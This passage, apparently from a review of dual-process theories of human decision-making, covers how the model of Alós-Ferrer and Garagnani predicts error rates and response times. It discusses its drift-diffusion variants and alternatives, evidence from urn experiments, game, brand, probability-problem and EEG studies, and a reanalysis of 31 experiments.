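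Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani use data from a version of the bat-and-ball problem with four possible answers: the correct 5 cents, the tempting 10 cents and two other prices. Suppose deliberation gives 5 cents 70% of the time, 10 cents 15% and another price 15%, while intuition gives 10 cents 90% of the time, 5 cents 9% and another price 1%. With the same Δ and mean times as before, people take an average of 0.97 seconds to answer 10 cents and 1.86 seconds to answer 5 cents. The other prices take 1.93 seconds, longer than the correct answer, because they almost always come from failed deliberation. Recording answers only as right or wrong would mix the two kinds of error and might hide this difference in response times.

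### Why fast errors in conflict are the least robust prediction

The basic model gives a process the same mean response time for all its answers, which is probably too simple. On neutral trials, errors tend to be as fast as correct answers or slower. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani therefore let each process be slower when it selects an option it does not favour. They still require intuition to be faster than deliberation when each selects its favoured option.

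Three of the four predictions hold under these weaker assumptions, because the added slowness either pushes in the same direction as the prediction or has no bearing on it. For example, deliberation's errors in alignment become slower still. Errors in conflict are different. They are fast on average because many come from intuition, but some come from deliberation, and those now take longer. If they take long enough, the average error is no longer fast. When only deliberation's times depend on the option, and there are two options, errors in conflict stay faster as long as deliberation's errors take less than

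R_D + Δ × (R_D − R_I) × (P_D + P_I − 1) / [(1 − P_D) × P(correct in conflict)]

where R_D is the time that deliberation takes to reach a correct answer. In the original example this limit is 5.0 seconds, so deliberation would have to be two and a half times as slow when it goes wrong. If intuition determines only a tenth of responses, the limit falls to about 2.4 seconds, and an extra 0.4 seconds is enough to reverse the prediction.

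This could explain why experimenters have long found that errors are often faster than correct answers when they tell people to hurry, and slower when they tell them to be careful. Suppose that errors from deliberation take 2.5 seconds, and that instructions to be careful lower Δ from 0.5 to 0.1. When the two processes conflict, errors then go from much faster than correct answers (1.23 against 1.85 seconds) to slightly slower (2.08 against 1.98). Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani suggest that people who are generally slow and accurate may also make slow errors because they rely on intuition less often.

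Varying difficulty across trials causes a similar problem. When two options are close in value, people take longer and make more mistakes, so errors come disproportionately from slow, hard trials even if only one process is involved. *Noise and Bias* deals with this by comparing decisions with similar differences in value. The urn task with equal prizes avoids most of the problem, because after a draw from the left urn, the better urn's probability of winning is always one ninth higher, whatever the ball's colour.

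### Two drift-diffusion processes

Up to this point the model does not describe what happens inside each process. Alós-Ferrer (2018), in *A dual-process diffusion model*, fills this gap by making each one a drift-diffusion process. The accumulated evidence starts at zero and moves at an average speed called the drift, μ, while random noise, σ, pushes it up and down. In the symmetric version, the two boundaries lie equally far from the start, at +θ and −θ. The probability of ending at the boundary that the drift points to, and the mean time to reach a boundary, are

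P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2|μ|θ / σ²))

R = (θ / |μ|) × (2P − 1)

A stronger drift makes a process more consistent and faster. If the two processes have the same boundaries and noise, both of Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's assumptions follow from one inequality, |μ_I| > |μ_D|. In the basic model, each process also has the same mean response time at both boundaries, so neither process alone has fast or slow errors, although the mixture has both.

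The upper boundary represents the correct answer. Deliberation favours that answer by definition, so its drift is always positive. In alignment trials, intuition also favours the correct answer, so both drifts are positive but differ in strength. In conflict trials, intuition favours the error, so its drift is negative.

The general discussion in the 2024 working paper by Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani reverses this, with both drifts positive in conflict. The labels appear to have been swapped by accident, since in the paper's introduction the intuitive process moves towards the intuitive answer. Two positive drifts would also make errors slow in conflict, which contradicts the paper's prediction.

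The diffusion version ties speed and consistency more tightly than the general model does. In the worked example, intuition is two and a half times as fast as deliberation and picks its favoured option 90% of the time. Two diffusion processes with the same boundaries and noise cannot produce this combination. With P_D = 0.7, P_I = 0.9 and R_D = 2.0 seconds, the formulas give R_I = 1.54 seconds, not 0.8. The gap in response time between errors and correct answers in conflict shrinks from 0.75 seconds to about 0.29. Intuition would have to pick its favoured option more than 99% of the time to be two and a half times as fast. An experimenter who expects diffusion processes should look for fairly small differences in response time, unless the intuitive process also needs less evidence before it responds.

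In general, errors in alignment are slow when (R_D − R_I) × (P_I − P_D) is positive. With two diffusion processes, the one with the stronger drift is both faster and more consistent, so the product is positive whichever process that is. Errors in alignment should therefore be slow even on easy trials, where deliberation may be the quicker process. The urn task includes such trials, because the correct answer is obvious after a ball from the right urn. In conflict, however, errors are faster only if intuition has the stronger drift, so when Alós-Ferrer applies the model to personal preferences, his predictions depend on whether the choice is easy or hard.

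### Two influences on one accumulator

A single diffusion process can also produce slow errors in alignment trials. Roger Ratcliff and Jeffrey Rouder showed in 1998 that this happens if the drift switches at random between a strong and a weak value, because most errors then come from the slower, weak-drift trials. An alignment trial in Alós-Ferrer's model is mathematically equivalent to this single process. The two-process version differs only in conflict trials, which have negative drift. Fast errors in those trials are its least robust prediction.

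A single accumulation of evidence can also produce all four predictions. According to *The Drift Diffusion Model* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers often use the starting point of the accumulation to represent a tendency to repeat past actions. If a win on machine A moves the gambler's starting point closer to the boundary for A, and a loss moves it away, the gambler reaches the boundary that reinforcement favours sooner and more often. In conflict, that boundary is the wrong one, so errors are common and fast, and correct answers are slower than in alignment. In alignment, it is the right one, so errors are rare and slow.

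Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani object that standard diffusion models can fit fast or slow errors but cannot predict them before seeing the data. The objection holds when the starting point varies at random, but it is weaker when the last outcome determines the shift, because an experimenter then knows the direction in advance. The models still differ in how long errors in conflict take. With a shifted starting point, they take exactly as long as correct answers in alignment, because both end at the nearer boundary. In the two-process model, they are faster than those correct answers, but a delay for noticing the conflict can hide the difference.

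Other models also combine the two influences in one accumulator. In a model that Rolf Ulrich and colleagues published in 2015, a controlled process drives the accumulation while an automatic one adds to or subtracts from the drift. They designed it to explain how the delay caused by conflict changes between fast and slow responses. Its predictions have no simple formulas, so researchers have to simulate them. In Diederich and Trueblood's model, the switch from intuition to deliberation happens at a random time. They applied the model to risky choices and did not examine whether errors are faster than correct answers.

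Some researchers explain decisions with one process instead of two. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) gave 128 people instructions on how to decide in a task that required inferences from uncertain cues. They then tested whether one network, in which cues and options strengthen or weaken each other, could account for both intuitive and deliberate decisions.

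### Choosing whether to deliberate

In *The Dual-Process Drift Diffusion Model* (Caplin and Martin, 2015), a person chooses which process responds, unlike in the models of Achtziger, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani. The person can respond automatically, almost at once and without accumulating evidence, or gather evidence until confidence reaches a threshold, as in the drift-diffusion model.

The gambler's casino shows why someone might choose not to deliberate. If 95% of nights are good, machine B is the better choice after any result on A and even after a loss on B, when it has a 63% chance of paying next time against 52% for A. A gambler who knows this gains nothing from updating and can keep playing B without thinking. When good and bad nights are equally common, updating is worth the effort. Caplin and Martin accordingly predict that better prior information makes automatic decisions more common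 and more accurate.

Response times in their experiment clustered around two values, as expected if some decisions were quick and automatic and others were considered. Automatic decisions were far less accurate than considered ones, and they became more common as prior information improved. A model with a fixed Δ does not predict this increase in automatic decisions. It could account for the increase only if Δ changed with the information, which would require a theory of why Δ changes.

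Ludwig and colleagues mention Caplin and Martin's model but set it aside for their test, partly because Caplin and Martin's evidence came from choices among three options. The two models also predict different response times for errors. If automatic decisions are less accurate than considered ones on every kind of trial, errors should be fast on every kind of trial. If the process is instead chosen at random and intuition is more consistent, errors should be slow when the two processes are aligned, because the fast process is then more accurate.

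*Noise and Bias* takes a position in between. In one extension, selection remains random, but people become more likely to hold back the heuristic as the difference in value between the options grows, because a mistake then has worse consequences. The main predictions still hold.

### A habit that imitates Bayes' rule

Another possibility is that deliberation comes first and intuition later copies it. Rahimian and Jadbabaie (2016), in *Bayesian Learning without Recall*, apply this idea to people in a social network who want to learn a fact about the world. In each period, everyone receives a private clue and sees what their neighbours did or believed in the previous period. Full Bayesian updating soon becomes very hard, because people have to work out what their neighbours learned from neighbours of their own.

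The first update is much easier, since each neighbour's first report reflects only that neighbour's own clue. Rahimian and Jadbabaie assume that people make this first inference deliberately, and that the intuitive system then applies the same formula in every later period. In their model, people forget their earlier observations and treat each new report as if it were an independent clue.

People who pass on opinions can end up counting the same evidence twice. Suppose Carol has one clue that makes a claim twice as likely to be true as false. She tells Ann and Bob, who have no evidence of their own and pass her opinion on to Dan. Dan hears odds of two to one from both and concludes that the odds are four to one, although there was only one clue. Rahimian and Jadbabaie show that when people report their full beliefs in this way, they are certain to learn the truth only if the network is a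 circle in which everyone listens to exactly one other person, so that no clue reaches anyone by two routes at once. In other connected networks, people can also be certain to learn the truth if they listen to a single neighbour picked at random in each period.

This differs from the Bayes-and-reinforcement models in two ways. Experience rather than chance determines which process responds, since deliberation handles the first case and intuition handles the rest. The intuitive process also has no built-in bias towards rewarded actions, and its errors come from using a correct formula where it no longer applies. A fast response can therefore agree with Bayes' rule, which fits De Neys's suggestion that correct intuitions come from practice.

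The idea partly fits the urn experiments. Someone who worked out the left urn correctly at the start would go on choosing correctly, and someone who got it wrong would repeat the mistake. That would explain why error rates did not fall over 60 rounds and why some people were almost always right while others were mostly wrong. It does not explain why students made more mistakes when the first draw paid. Rahimian and Jadbabaie do not model response times, so their account does not directly predict how fast errors are.

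### A mixture for choices alone

Economists have also built mixtures that leave out response times. In the model of Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, deliberation always picks the best option on the menu. Intuition picks each option with a probability proportional to a weight w, which might reflect how familiar or eye-catching the option is. Economists know this proportional rule as the Luce rule. If α is the probability that deliberation determines the choice, so that α = 1 − Δ, the probability of choosing option x from a menu S is

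P(x from S) = (1 − α) × w(x) / (sum of the weights in S) + α × [1 if x is the best option in S, otherwise 0]

Masatlioglu and Vu intend α to cover both the parallel-competitive and the default-interventionist design. The formula contains no times, so it doesn't distinguish the two.

The advantage is that we can infer the hidden quantities from choices. Suppose α = 0.5 and all options have equal weight. When choosing between x and y, where x is better, people choose x 75% of the time and y 25%, a ratio of three to one. Adding a third, inferior option z changes the probabilities to about 67%, 17% and 17%. The ratio of x to y rises to four to one because z takes choices only from the intuitive part of the mixture. Under the Luce rule alone, the ratio would stay the same no matter how many options were added. Masatlioglu and Vu prove that choices from all menus of two and three options are enough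 to determine α, the ranking of the options and their relative weights.

A single pair of options cannot separate α from the weights, because many combinations of them produce the same 75%. The urn task offers only two urns, so it has no menus with an added option. *Part-Time Bayesians* instead estimates how much people rely on each rule from how their choices follow wins and losses. Masatlioglu and Vu's method also depends on its assumptions about each process. If adding z made people think less carefully, α would change with the menu and the simple calculation would fail, so Masatlioglu and Vu extend the model to allow for this.

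In Masatlioglu and Vu's basic model, deliberation is perfect and intuition is variable, so every mistake comes from intuition. In Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's model, intuition is less variable than deliberation. If one added response times to Masatlioglu and Vu's basic model and made intuition the faster process, errors would be fast in both alignment and conflict. Slow errors in alignment would therefore be evidence against this version, unless deliberation could also make mistakes, as it can in one of the model's extensions.

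## Tests of the predicted errors and response times

*Fast or Rational?* introduced Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer's model and tested it with Charness and Levin's two urns. In this task, Bayes' rule and reinforcement conflict after a first ball from the left urn and agree after one from the right. Participants chose the urn for some first draws and were assigned it for others, and the experimenters timed the second draws.

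As predicted, correct answers took longer than errors in conflict but less time than errors in alignment, and decisions took longer in conflict than in alignment. *Moderators of Automatic and Controlled Processes in Economic Decision Making* (Li, 2016), a dissertation that both of them supervised, reports more fast errors than slow ones in conflict and more slow errors than fast ones in alignment. Error rates were close to those in Charness and Levin's sessions.

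The experiment also varied pay and feedback. Some participants earned twice as much per winning ball as others, yet their error rates were no lower. Another group earned nothing for the first ball and learned the winning colour only just before the second draw, as in Charness and Levin's information-only treatment. According to *Part-Time Bayesians*, people relied less on win-stay, lose-shift when the first ball did not pay. If participants had erred through lack of effort, higher pay should have helped, although even the doubled payment was small. Removing the win signal should have made no difference if the calculation had been too hard for them.

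### Inertia as a third influence

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked in their 2016 paper whether inertia behaves like another automatic process. One of their two studies was the Cologne repetition of the urn task, with 44 students. The other used urns with new contents and had 45 students. In one state, the left urn held two black and four white balls, and the right urn held four black and two white. In the other state, the contents were swapped.

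With these urns, a win is evidence for the urn it came from. After a win, staying wins with probability 5/9 and switching with probability 4/9, and after a loss these probabilities are reversed. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore always agrees with Bayes' rule, and inertia conflicts with it only after a loss. Students chose the wrong urn after 22% of losses and 10% of wins, as expected if inertia kept some of them at the urn that had just lost.

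In the original task, inertia conflicts with Bayes' rule after a loss from the right urn and after a win from the left urn, because switching is correct in both cases. The table gives the median response times for second draws.

| First draw | After a win | After a loss | Inertia conflicts with Bayes' rule | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New urns, free | 787 ms | 933 ms | after a loss | yes |
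| New urns, forced | 1,069 ms | 1,038 ms | after a loss | no |
| Original right urn | 666 ms | 878 ms | after a loss | yes |
| Original left urn, free | 926 ms | 1,019 ms | after a win | no |
| Original left urn, forced | 1,671 ms | 2,182 ms | after a win | yes |

After a first draw from the right, students were about 0.2 seconds slower when inertia conflicted with Bayes' rule. After a first draw from the left, the overall median times were nearly the same, at 1,579 ms in conflict and 1,595 ms in agreement. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that inertia is a subtle process that reinforcement can partly mask.

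A simpler explanation for the response times is that students habitually paused after a loss. Wherever the gap is reliable, they took longer after a loss than after a win, even on forced draws from the left urn, where inertia should have made them slower after a win. Such a habit would explain all three gaps, but not why losses on forced draws from the new urns caused no delay. Pressing the same key twice may also be quicker than changing keys, which would shorten the times after a win on the right.

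The errors are stronger evidence for inertia, because their pattern changed with the urns. Students erred more after losses with the new urns, but more after wins when they had freely started on the original left urn. In both cases, inertia favours the wrong urn. In both studies, students who scored higher on a questionnaire about their desire to be consistent also made more errors when inertia opposed Bayes' rule.

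### Games and brands

Other experiments have tested the model outside the urn task, and Ludwig and colleagues summarise three of them. Spiliopoulos (2018), in *The determinants of response time in a repeated constant-sum game*, analysed people's repeated games against computer opponents that could exploit predictable habits. The two players in such a game divide a fixed total, so one can gain only at the other's expense. The heuristic was win-stay, lose-shift, which soon makes a player easy to beat because it always repeats winning moves. The deliberative process looked for patterns in the whole history of play, which demands a lot of working memory. Errors were faster than correct responses when the two processes conflicted, and slower when they agreed.

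This result matches the urn result most closely because the intuitive process is the same. However, an error here is a move that conflicts with the pattern search. No move in the game is best against every opponent, so the experiment tests the competition between two processes and has little to do with Bayes' rule.

In an experiment that Alós-Ferrer and Alexander Ritschel reported in 2019, participants ran competing firms and chose how much to produce. The market price fell as total output rose. Deliberation meant working out the most profitable output given what competitors were producing, and the heuristic was to imitate other firms. The three response-time predictions held with more than two options and response times of up to 14 seconds.

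In his 2018 paper on the diffusion version of the model, Alós-Ferrer also reanalysed a shopping experiment. People chose between a famous and an unknown brand, each with a customer star rating. When the ratings favoured the unknown brand, those who picked the famous one decided faster than the rest. When the ratings also favoured the famous brand, those who picked the unknown one were slower.

### Slow probability problems

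All of these decisions took seconds. To test whether the predictions also hold for problems that take half a minute, Ludwig and colleagues gave 95 people 20 written problems, the first for practice. The problems were of three types. Each problem had a conflict version and an alignment version, and each participant saw only one of the two.

In base-rate problems, someone fits the stereotype of an engineer but comes from a group made up mostly of lawyers, so the description favours "engineer" and the base rate favours "lawyer". In conjunction problems, people had to combine probabilities. For example, a company can hire one agency that meets its deadlines 60% of the time, or two that meet theirs 70% and 80% of the time. The pair looks better, but both will be on time in only 56% of cases (0.7 × 0.8). In ratio problems, larger numbers make the worse option look more attractive, as when 19 winning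 envelopes out of 100 seem better than 2 out of 10.

Because the texts differed in length, Ludwig and colleagues divided each response time by the number of words. The table shows average error rates and times in milliseconds per word.

| Problem type | Alignment: errors | Time if correct | Time if wrong | Conflict: errors | Time if correct | Time if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rates | 15% | 412 | 479 | 58% | 428 | 436 |
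| Conjunctions | 24% | 416 | 448 | 47% | 462 | 464 |
| Ratios | 45% | 539 | 537 | 29% | 568 | 524 |

Two of the three response-time predictions held. When the analysis controlled for problem type, errors in alignment took about 12% longer than correct answers, and correct answers took about 8% longer in conflict than in alignment. For a base-rate problem of average length (84 words), an error in alignment took about 40 seconds and a correct answer about 35.

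Errors in conflict were not reliably faster than correct answers. A simple comparison gave a small difference in the predicted direction, but after adjustment for problem type the estimate was close to zero (95% confidence interval from about 6% faster to 5% slower). The experiment could detect a 12% difference in alignment, so it probably would have detected one of similar size in conflict. The paper's abstract lists the hypotheses in a different order from the main text, so a reader who relies on the abstract will reverse the two results for errors.

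The ratio problems challenge the model more than the missing speed difference does. People made more errors when the heuristic supposedly favoured the correct answer (45%) than when it favoured the wrong one (29%). The model cannot produce this pattern if deliberation is equally good in both versions. Either the alignment versions were harder or these participants were not intuitively drawn to large numbers. Ludwig and colleagues attribute the variation in error rates to substantial differences in difficulty and advise against drawing strong conclusions about any single type of problem.

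### The reanalysis of 31 experiments

The largest test uses data that other researchers had collected for other purposes. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani gathered 20 datasets from the recent literature, with 2,792 participants. Each dataset had to record both choices and response times, come from a task where two interacting processes could plausibly explain behavior, and allow conflict trials to be distinguished from alignment trials. The datasets yielded 31 experiments, and they tested four predictions in each, for 124 tests in total.

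Most of the tasks involve a misleading cue. In the flanker task, people report the direction of a central arrow while the arrows on either side point the same way or the opposite way. In an imitation experiment, people lifted their index finger when they saw a "1" and their middle finger when they saw a "2". The number appeared next to a picture of a hand lifting one of those fingers. In other tasks, a hint told people which way a cloud of dots would probably move, but the hint was sometimes wrong.

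One attention experiment used Bayes' rule to define the correct answer. Twelve people saw four striped patches and then judged whether the tilt of one patch came from a narrow or a wide range. Beforehand, a cue usually indicated the patch they would be asked about, but sometimes a different one. Conflict arose only when the cue was wrong and the cued patch called for a different answer, which happened in about 6% of trials. The results matched all four predictions.

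For each test, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani calculated a difference for every participant, such as the one between their average response times for errors and correct answers. They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranking the differences by size and checking whether those in the predicted direction outweighed the others. Of the 124 tests, 104 were significant at the 1% level.

| Prediction | Significant at 1% | At 5% only | At 10% only | Not significant |
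|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers slower in conflict than in alignment | 29 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Errors commoner in conflict than in alignment | 29 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Errors faster than correct answers in conflict | 21 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Errors slower than correct answers in alignment | 25 | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Ten of the 20 weaker results concern the prediction of fast errors in conflict. In the basic model, this prediction requires fewer assumptions than the prediction of slow errors in alignment, but it is the only one of the four that can fail if deliberation is slower when it leads to the wrong choice.

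Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani have explanations for some of the failures. In one Stroop experiment, people learned to associate nonsense words with colours, such as PLESK with red. These words then interfered with naming ink colours much as real colour words do, and all four predictions held. Other nonsense words were linked to colours only indirectly. For example, people learned to associate SMELK with PLESK but never with red. These words also led to more errors and slower correct answers, but neither prediction about the speed of errors held. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani point out that the model predicts this if the two processes are equally fast, as they may be when the association takes several steps. This is plausible, but they had no independent measure of how automatic the association was. They could use the same explanation for any experiment in which only the predictions about the speed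 of errors fail.

They attribute another failure to a weak incentive. In that experiment, people judged which of two colours filled more of a flickering checkerboard, and one colour earned three times as many points as the other. The points had no cash value, so people may have been only slightly biased towards the colour that earned more points.

The 2024 working paper reports its results inconsistently for the Simon task, in which people report an arrow's direction and ignore its position. The summary table lists fast errors in conflict as the failed prediction, while the text gives slow errors in alignment. According to the text, most people made no errors in alignment, which left few participants for the test.

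*A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* (Fontanesi, Gluth and colleagues, 2019) provided the only experiment with learning from reward, which it used for its own model. Three of the four predictions held at the 1% level, but errors in conflict were not reliably faster than correct answers. With only 27 people, the test could miss a moderate effect, because the effect size (z divided by the square root of the number of people) must reach about 0.38 to be significant at 5%, and values between 0.3 and 0.5 count as medium. Yet the same people were enough to show slow errors in alignment. This dataset is the closest to the gambler's situation, so the lack of reliably fast errors in conflict matters more here than it would in a flanker task.

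### How the choice of datasets affects the result

The count of 104 out of 124 overstates the evidence for the model, partly because many tests repeat what psychologists already knew. Researchers designed the Stroop, Simon and flanker tasks to make misleading stimuli cause delays and errors, so it was almost certain that people would be slower and less accurate in conflict in those tasks. Across all 31 experiments, these two predictions account for 58 of the 104 results. The speed of errors is a stricter test, but its outcome was sometimes predictable too. Corey White and colleagues had reported in 2011 that errors in the flanker task were slow when the arrows matched and fast when they didn't.

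The tests are also not independent. The 275 people in the Stroop study supplied the data for three of the 31 experiments, as did the 123 people in one of the flanker studies and the 260 people who solved reasoning problems.

By Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani's classification, only four of the 31 experiments concern decision-making: syllogisms, base-rate questions, the Cognitive Reflection Test (which includes the bat-and-ball problem) and the reward-learning task. Of the rest, 12 concern cognitive control, seven attention, four social cognition and four memory. Errors in conflict were fast at the 1% level in one of the four decision-making experiments and in 20 of the other 27. At the 5% level, they were fast in two of the four and 21 of the 27. Four experiments are too few for a firm comparison, but together with the results of Ludwig and colleagues, they suggest that fast errors occur less consistently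 when people think about a problem than when they react to a stimulus.

The criteria for inclusion may also have favoured the model. A task qualifies only if the researcher can name two processes and identify conflict trials, which is easiest where a misleading cue has an obvious effect. Tasks in which the intuitive answer is unclear, like the ratio problems, are harder to include and probably less likely to fit. In a few cases, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also had to choose which part of a study to use. For example, they took the Simon task from a study of adolescents but left out its flanker task, because participants made errors in at most about 1% of flanker trials. These decisions are reasonable, but other researchers might have made different ones.

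None of the original researchers set out to test the model, so they could not have adjusted their designs to suit it. The effects are also large enough to matter, and most of those for the speed of errors were medium to large. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report the same 20 datasets and 31 experiments in the version published in 2026.

### Are conflict trials simply harder?

The second draw takes more calculation after a left draw than after a right one. A sceptic can therefore argue that people make more errors and take longer after a left draw because the problem is harder, not because of reinforcement.

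Treatments without a win signal most directly test whether errors come from reinforcement or from the difficulty of the problem, since they leave the urns and the arithmetic unchanged. In Charness and Levin's sessions, removing the payment and the win signal cut the error rate after a left draw from about 48% to about 28%. That drop is roughly 20 of the 43 percentage points separating the error rate when the two processes conflict from the rate when they agree. The remaining 23 points may well reflect difficulty.

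The two Cologne studies can also be compared with each other, because their alignment trials differ in difficulty. The new urns required the same belief update as a draw from the original left urn, and the better urn's probability of winning was again higher by 1/9, but reinforcement now favoured the better urn. The error rates below are averages over wins and losses.

| Second draw | Needs updating | Reinforcement | Error rate | Median times |
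|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original urns, after a right draw | no | agrees | 3% | 666 to 878 ms |
| New urns | yes | agrees | 16% | 903 to 973 ms |
| Original urns, after a left draw | yes | conflicts | 53% | 1,579 to 1,595 ms |

Adding the need to update raised the error rate by about 13 percentage points, and adding the conflict raised it by another 37. Response times showed a similar pattern. The studies used different students. The new urns are also symmetrical, so some students may have seen the answer without any arithmetic. Even so, the updating problems with and without conflict look about equally hard on paper, so a difference in difficulty seems unlikely to explain such a large increase in errors.

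A task with conflict and alignment trials of similar difficulty would be better still. *Part-Time Bayesians*, by Alós-Ferrer and his co-workers, uses such a task, in which people bet on the colour of balls from an urn chosen at random from three. Participants draw without replacement and need Bayes' rule in every trial. The best second bet is on the colour not just drawn when each urn holds four balls, which conflicts with reinforcement, and on the colour just drawn when each holds six, which aligns with it.

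Many of the experiments in the reanalysis avoid the problem in another way. Moving dots are no harder to see when a hint about their direction is wrong than when it is right. Errors were still fast after a wrong hint and slow after a right one, which a difference in difficulty alone would not predict.

Ludwig and colleagues also argue that if conflict problems were merely harder, people should take longer to make errors on them than on alignment problems, but error times did not differ. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the basic two-process model also predicts a difference, in the opposite direction. In the worked example from the last section, errors took 1.10 seconds in conflict and 1.70 seconds in alignment. Finding no difference fits a mixture of the two explanations, in which difficulty or the time needed to notice a conflict slows errors that would otherwise be fast.

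*Bayesian Updating, Incentives, and Removal of Valence* (Alós-Ferrer, 2021) describes a larger planned online experiment, with 600 people, that removes the win signal and pays between 1 and 25 pence per winning ball. The registry entry gives no results. A related entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *Continuous Incentives, Removal of Valence, and Bayesian Updating (online UZH)*, lists the response times of errors and correct decisions as an outcome, but only for the baseline treatment. The most useful comparison would be between the speed of errors with and without the signal, because if reinforcement causes the fast errors after a left draw, they should become slower once the signal is gone.

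### Explanations with a single process

One process may be enough to explain the results even if conflict trials are no harder. Some single-process models are easy to reject, such as Poisson counter models, in which each option has a counter that collects evidence at random moments until one counter reaches its target. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani note that these models predict that errors are always slow, so fast errors in conflict trials are evidence against them.

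Drift-diffusion models are more flexible, since random variation in the drift can make errors slow and random variation in the starting point can make them fast. But neither kind of variation can make errors fast in conflict trials and slow in alignment trials within the same experiment unless the researcher gives each kind of trial its own settings, which amounts to fitting the pattern after seeing it.

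A starting point that moves in a known direction is a stronger alternative explanation. Suppose evidence accumulates with a drift of 1 per second and noise of 1 towards boundaries at +1 and −1. If it starts in the middle, a person is right 88% of the time, and errors and correct answers both take 0.76 seconds on average. Now suppose a cue or the last outcome moves the start halfway to the boundary it favours.

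| Trial | Error rate | Mean time if correct | Mean time if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3% | 0.42 s | 0.99 s |
| Conflict | 36% | 0.99 s | 0.42 s |

A single process with a shifted starting point and the same drift in every trial also produces all four predictions. The cue experiments help answer the objection about difficulty, but they fit this explanation particularly well, because a hint about which answer is likelier is a good reason to start closer to it. Treatments without a win signal don't distinguish the two models either, because without a win nothing triggers reinforcement or shifts the starting point.

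A shifted starting point makes errors in conflict exactly as fast as correct answers in alignment, while the basic two-process model makes them faster. In the data from Ludwig and colleagues, errors in conflict took longer than correct answers in alignment for base rates (436 against 412 ms per word) and conjunctions (464 against 416), and were slightly faster for ratios (524 against 539). The basic two-process model fits these results poorly. The extended version can fit them because it allows extra time for noticing a conflict, but the more such additions a model needs, the weaker the evidence from its success. Reporting this comparison for all 31 experiments would take little work and would help narrow the choice between models, provided that the researchers could also estimate that extra time separately.

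The single process can also be a network. In parallel constraint satisfaction, cues and options strengthen or weaken each other until the pattern of activation settles, and the option with the most activation is chosen. The network takes more rounds to settle when cues support different options, so conflict slows its response without a second process.

Whether such a network can also explain the speed of errors depends on where chance enters. If chance enters only after the network has settled, errors and correct answers to the same problem should take equally long, and the fast errors in Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer's urn experiment would be evidence against it. If chance also affects the input cues, the network might occasionally settle quickly on the wrong urn after a misleading win, and it could then reproduce the two-process pattern.

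## How pay, feedback and goals change which process decides

Paying people more for correct answers ought to make them think harder. Full Bayesian updating is demanding, so people may fall back on easier rules partly because they are unwilling to do the work, an explanation that Bennett (2019), in *Monetary feedback modulates performance and electrophysiological indices of belief*, calls motivational. On many tasks, higher pay does increase effort. Osborn Popp (2025) cites an experiment in which people compared the numbers of seven-sided and nine-sided shapes on a crowded screen. When a trial paid more, they spent longer on it and did better. In the urn task, however, people made no fewer errors when Achtziger and Alós-Ferrer doubled the prize in *Fast or Rational?*

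One possible reason is that a larger prize also makes the first ball more exciting. Suppose a winning ball pays m. Before the first draw, a ball from the left urn is worth m/2 on average, so a black ball is m/2 better than expected and a white ball is m/2 worse. Doubling the prize doubles both differences, which strengthens the win-or-loss signal that triggers reinforcement, but the ball's colour provides the same evidence for Bayes' rule.

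In the two-process model, the two effects of pay can cancel out. In the worked example, where each process determines half of the responses, people make errors in 60% of conflict trials. If higher pay makes deliberation correct 80% of the time instead of 70%, errors fall to 55%. If it also raises the process-selection probability, Δ, from 0.50 to 0.57, errors return to 60%. The changes would still be detectable because errors in conflict would become faster (0.97 instead of 1.10 seconds) and errors in alignment would fall from 20% to 14%.

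### The brain's response to wins and losses

Achtziger, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues (2015), in *Higher incentives can impair performance*, looked for an effect of pay on reinforcement in the brain. They recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) during the urn task, and paid some participants twice as much per winning ball as others. They focused on the feedback-related negativity, a dip in voltage about 200 to 300 milliseconds after a person sees an outcome, which is typically larger after bad outcomes than after good ones. *Single-Trial Event-Related Potential Correlates of Belief Updating* describes a theory that the dip reflects the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward a person expected and the reward they received.

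Participants with higher pay did not make fewer errors. Those among them with a larger feedback-related negativity made more errors when reinforcement and Bayes' rule conflicted, but there was no such link among participants with lower pay. This brain response comes well before the second choice, so Achtziger and colleagues conclude that higher pay makes the win or loss more prominent, and that people who react strongly to it then rely more on reinforcement.

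The title of their paper goes further than the error rates support, because average performance was no worse with higher pay. If higher pay harmed the people with strong responses, it must have helped others. Each person saw only one level of pay, so the experiment could not show that anyone's response grew with the prize. A link that is significant in one group but not in another may still be about equally strong in both.

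The interpretation also depends on whether the feedback-related negativity measures reinforcement, and the evidence on that is mixed. Wurm, Ernst and Steinhauser (2020) gave people a two-stage task and varied how predictably the first stage led to the second. The negativity did not depend on people's internal model of the task, which is what one would expect from a simple reward signal. But Reiter, Koch and colleagues (2016), in *The Feedback-related Negativity Code Components of Abstract Inference during Reward-based Decision-making*, found that the negativity also reflects inference about options that people did not choose. The urn task requires similar inference, because a ball from the left urn is also evidence about the right one.

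In the first experiment of *Bayesian Updating in the EEG* (Hügelschäfer, 2011), people with a larger feedback-related negativity were more prone to the reinforcement heuristic. In a version of the task without the heuristic, people were better at Bayesian updating, but differences between them were still related to the same brain response. This suggests that the response does not measure reinforcement alone, because such a measure should not predict behaviour when there is nothing to reinforce.

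*Motivational States and Incentives*, a project summary from Germany's main research funder, the DFG, reports another awkward result. Participants who formed intentions designed to reduce reinforcement had a larger feedback-related negativity than a control group. One explanation is that this response partly measures how closely people attend to the ball. Higher pay would then increase attention, which people could use either to update their beliefs or to repeat a choice that won. The urn task makes these possibilities hard to separate because the same ball determines the player's pay and provides the evidence.

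### Pupil size as a measure of effort

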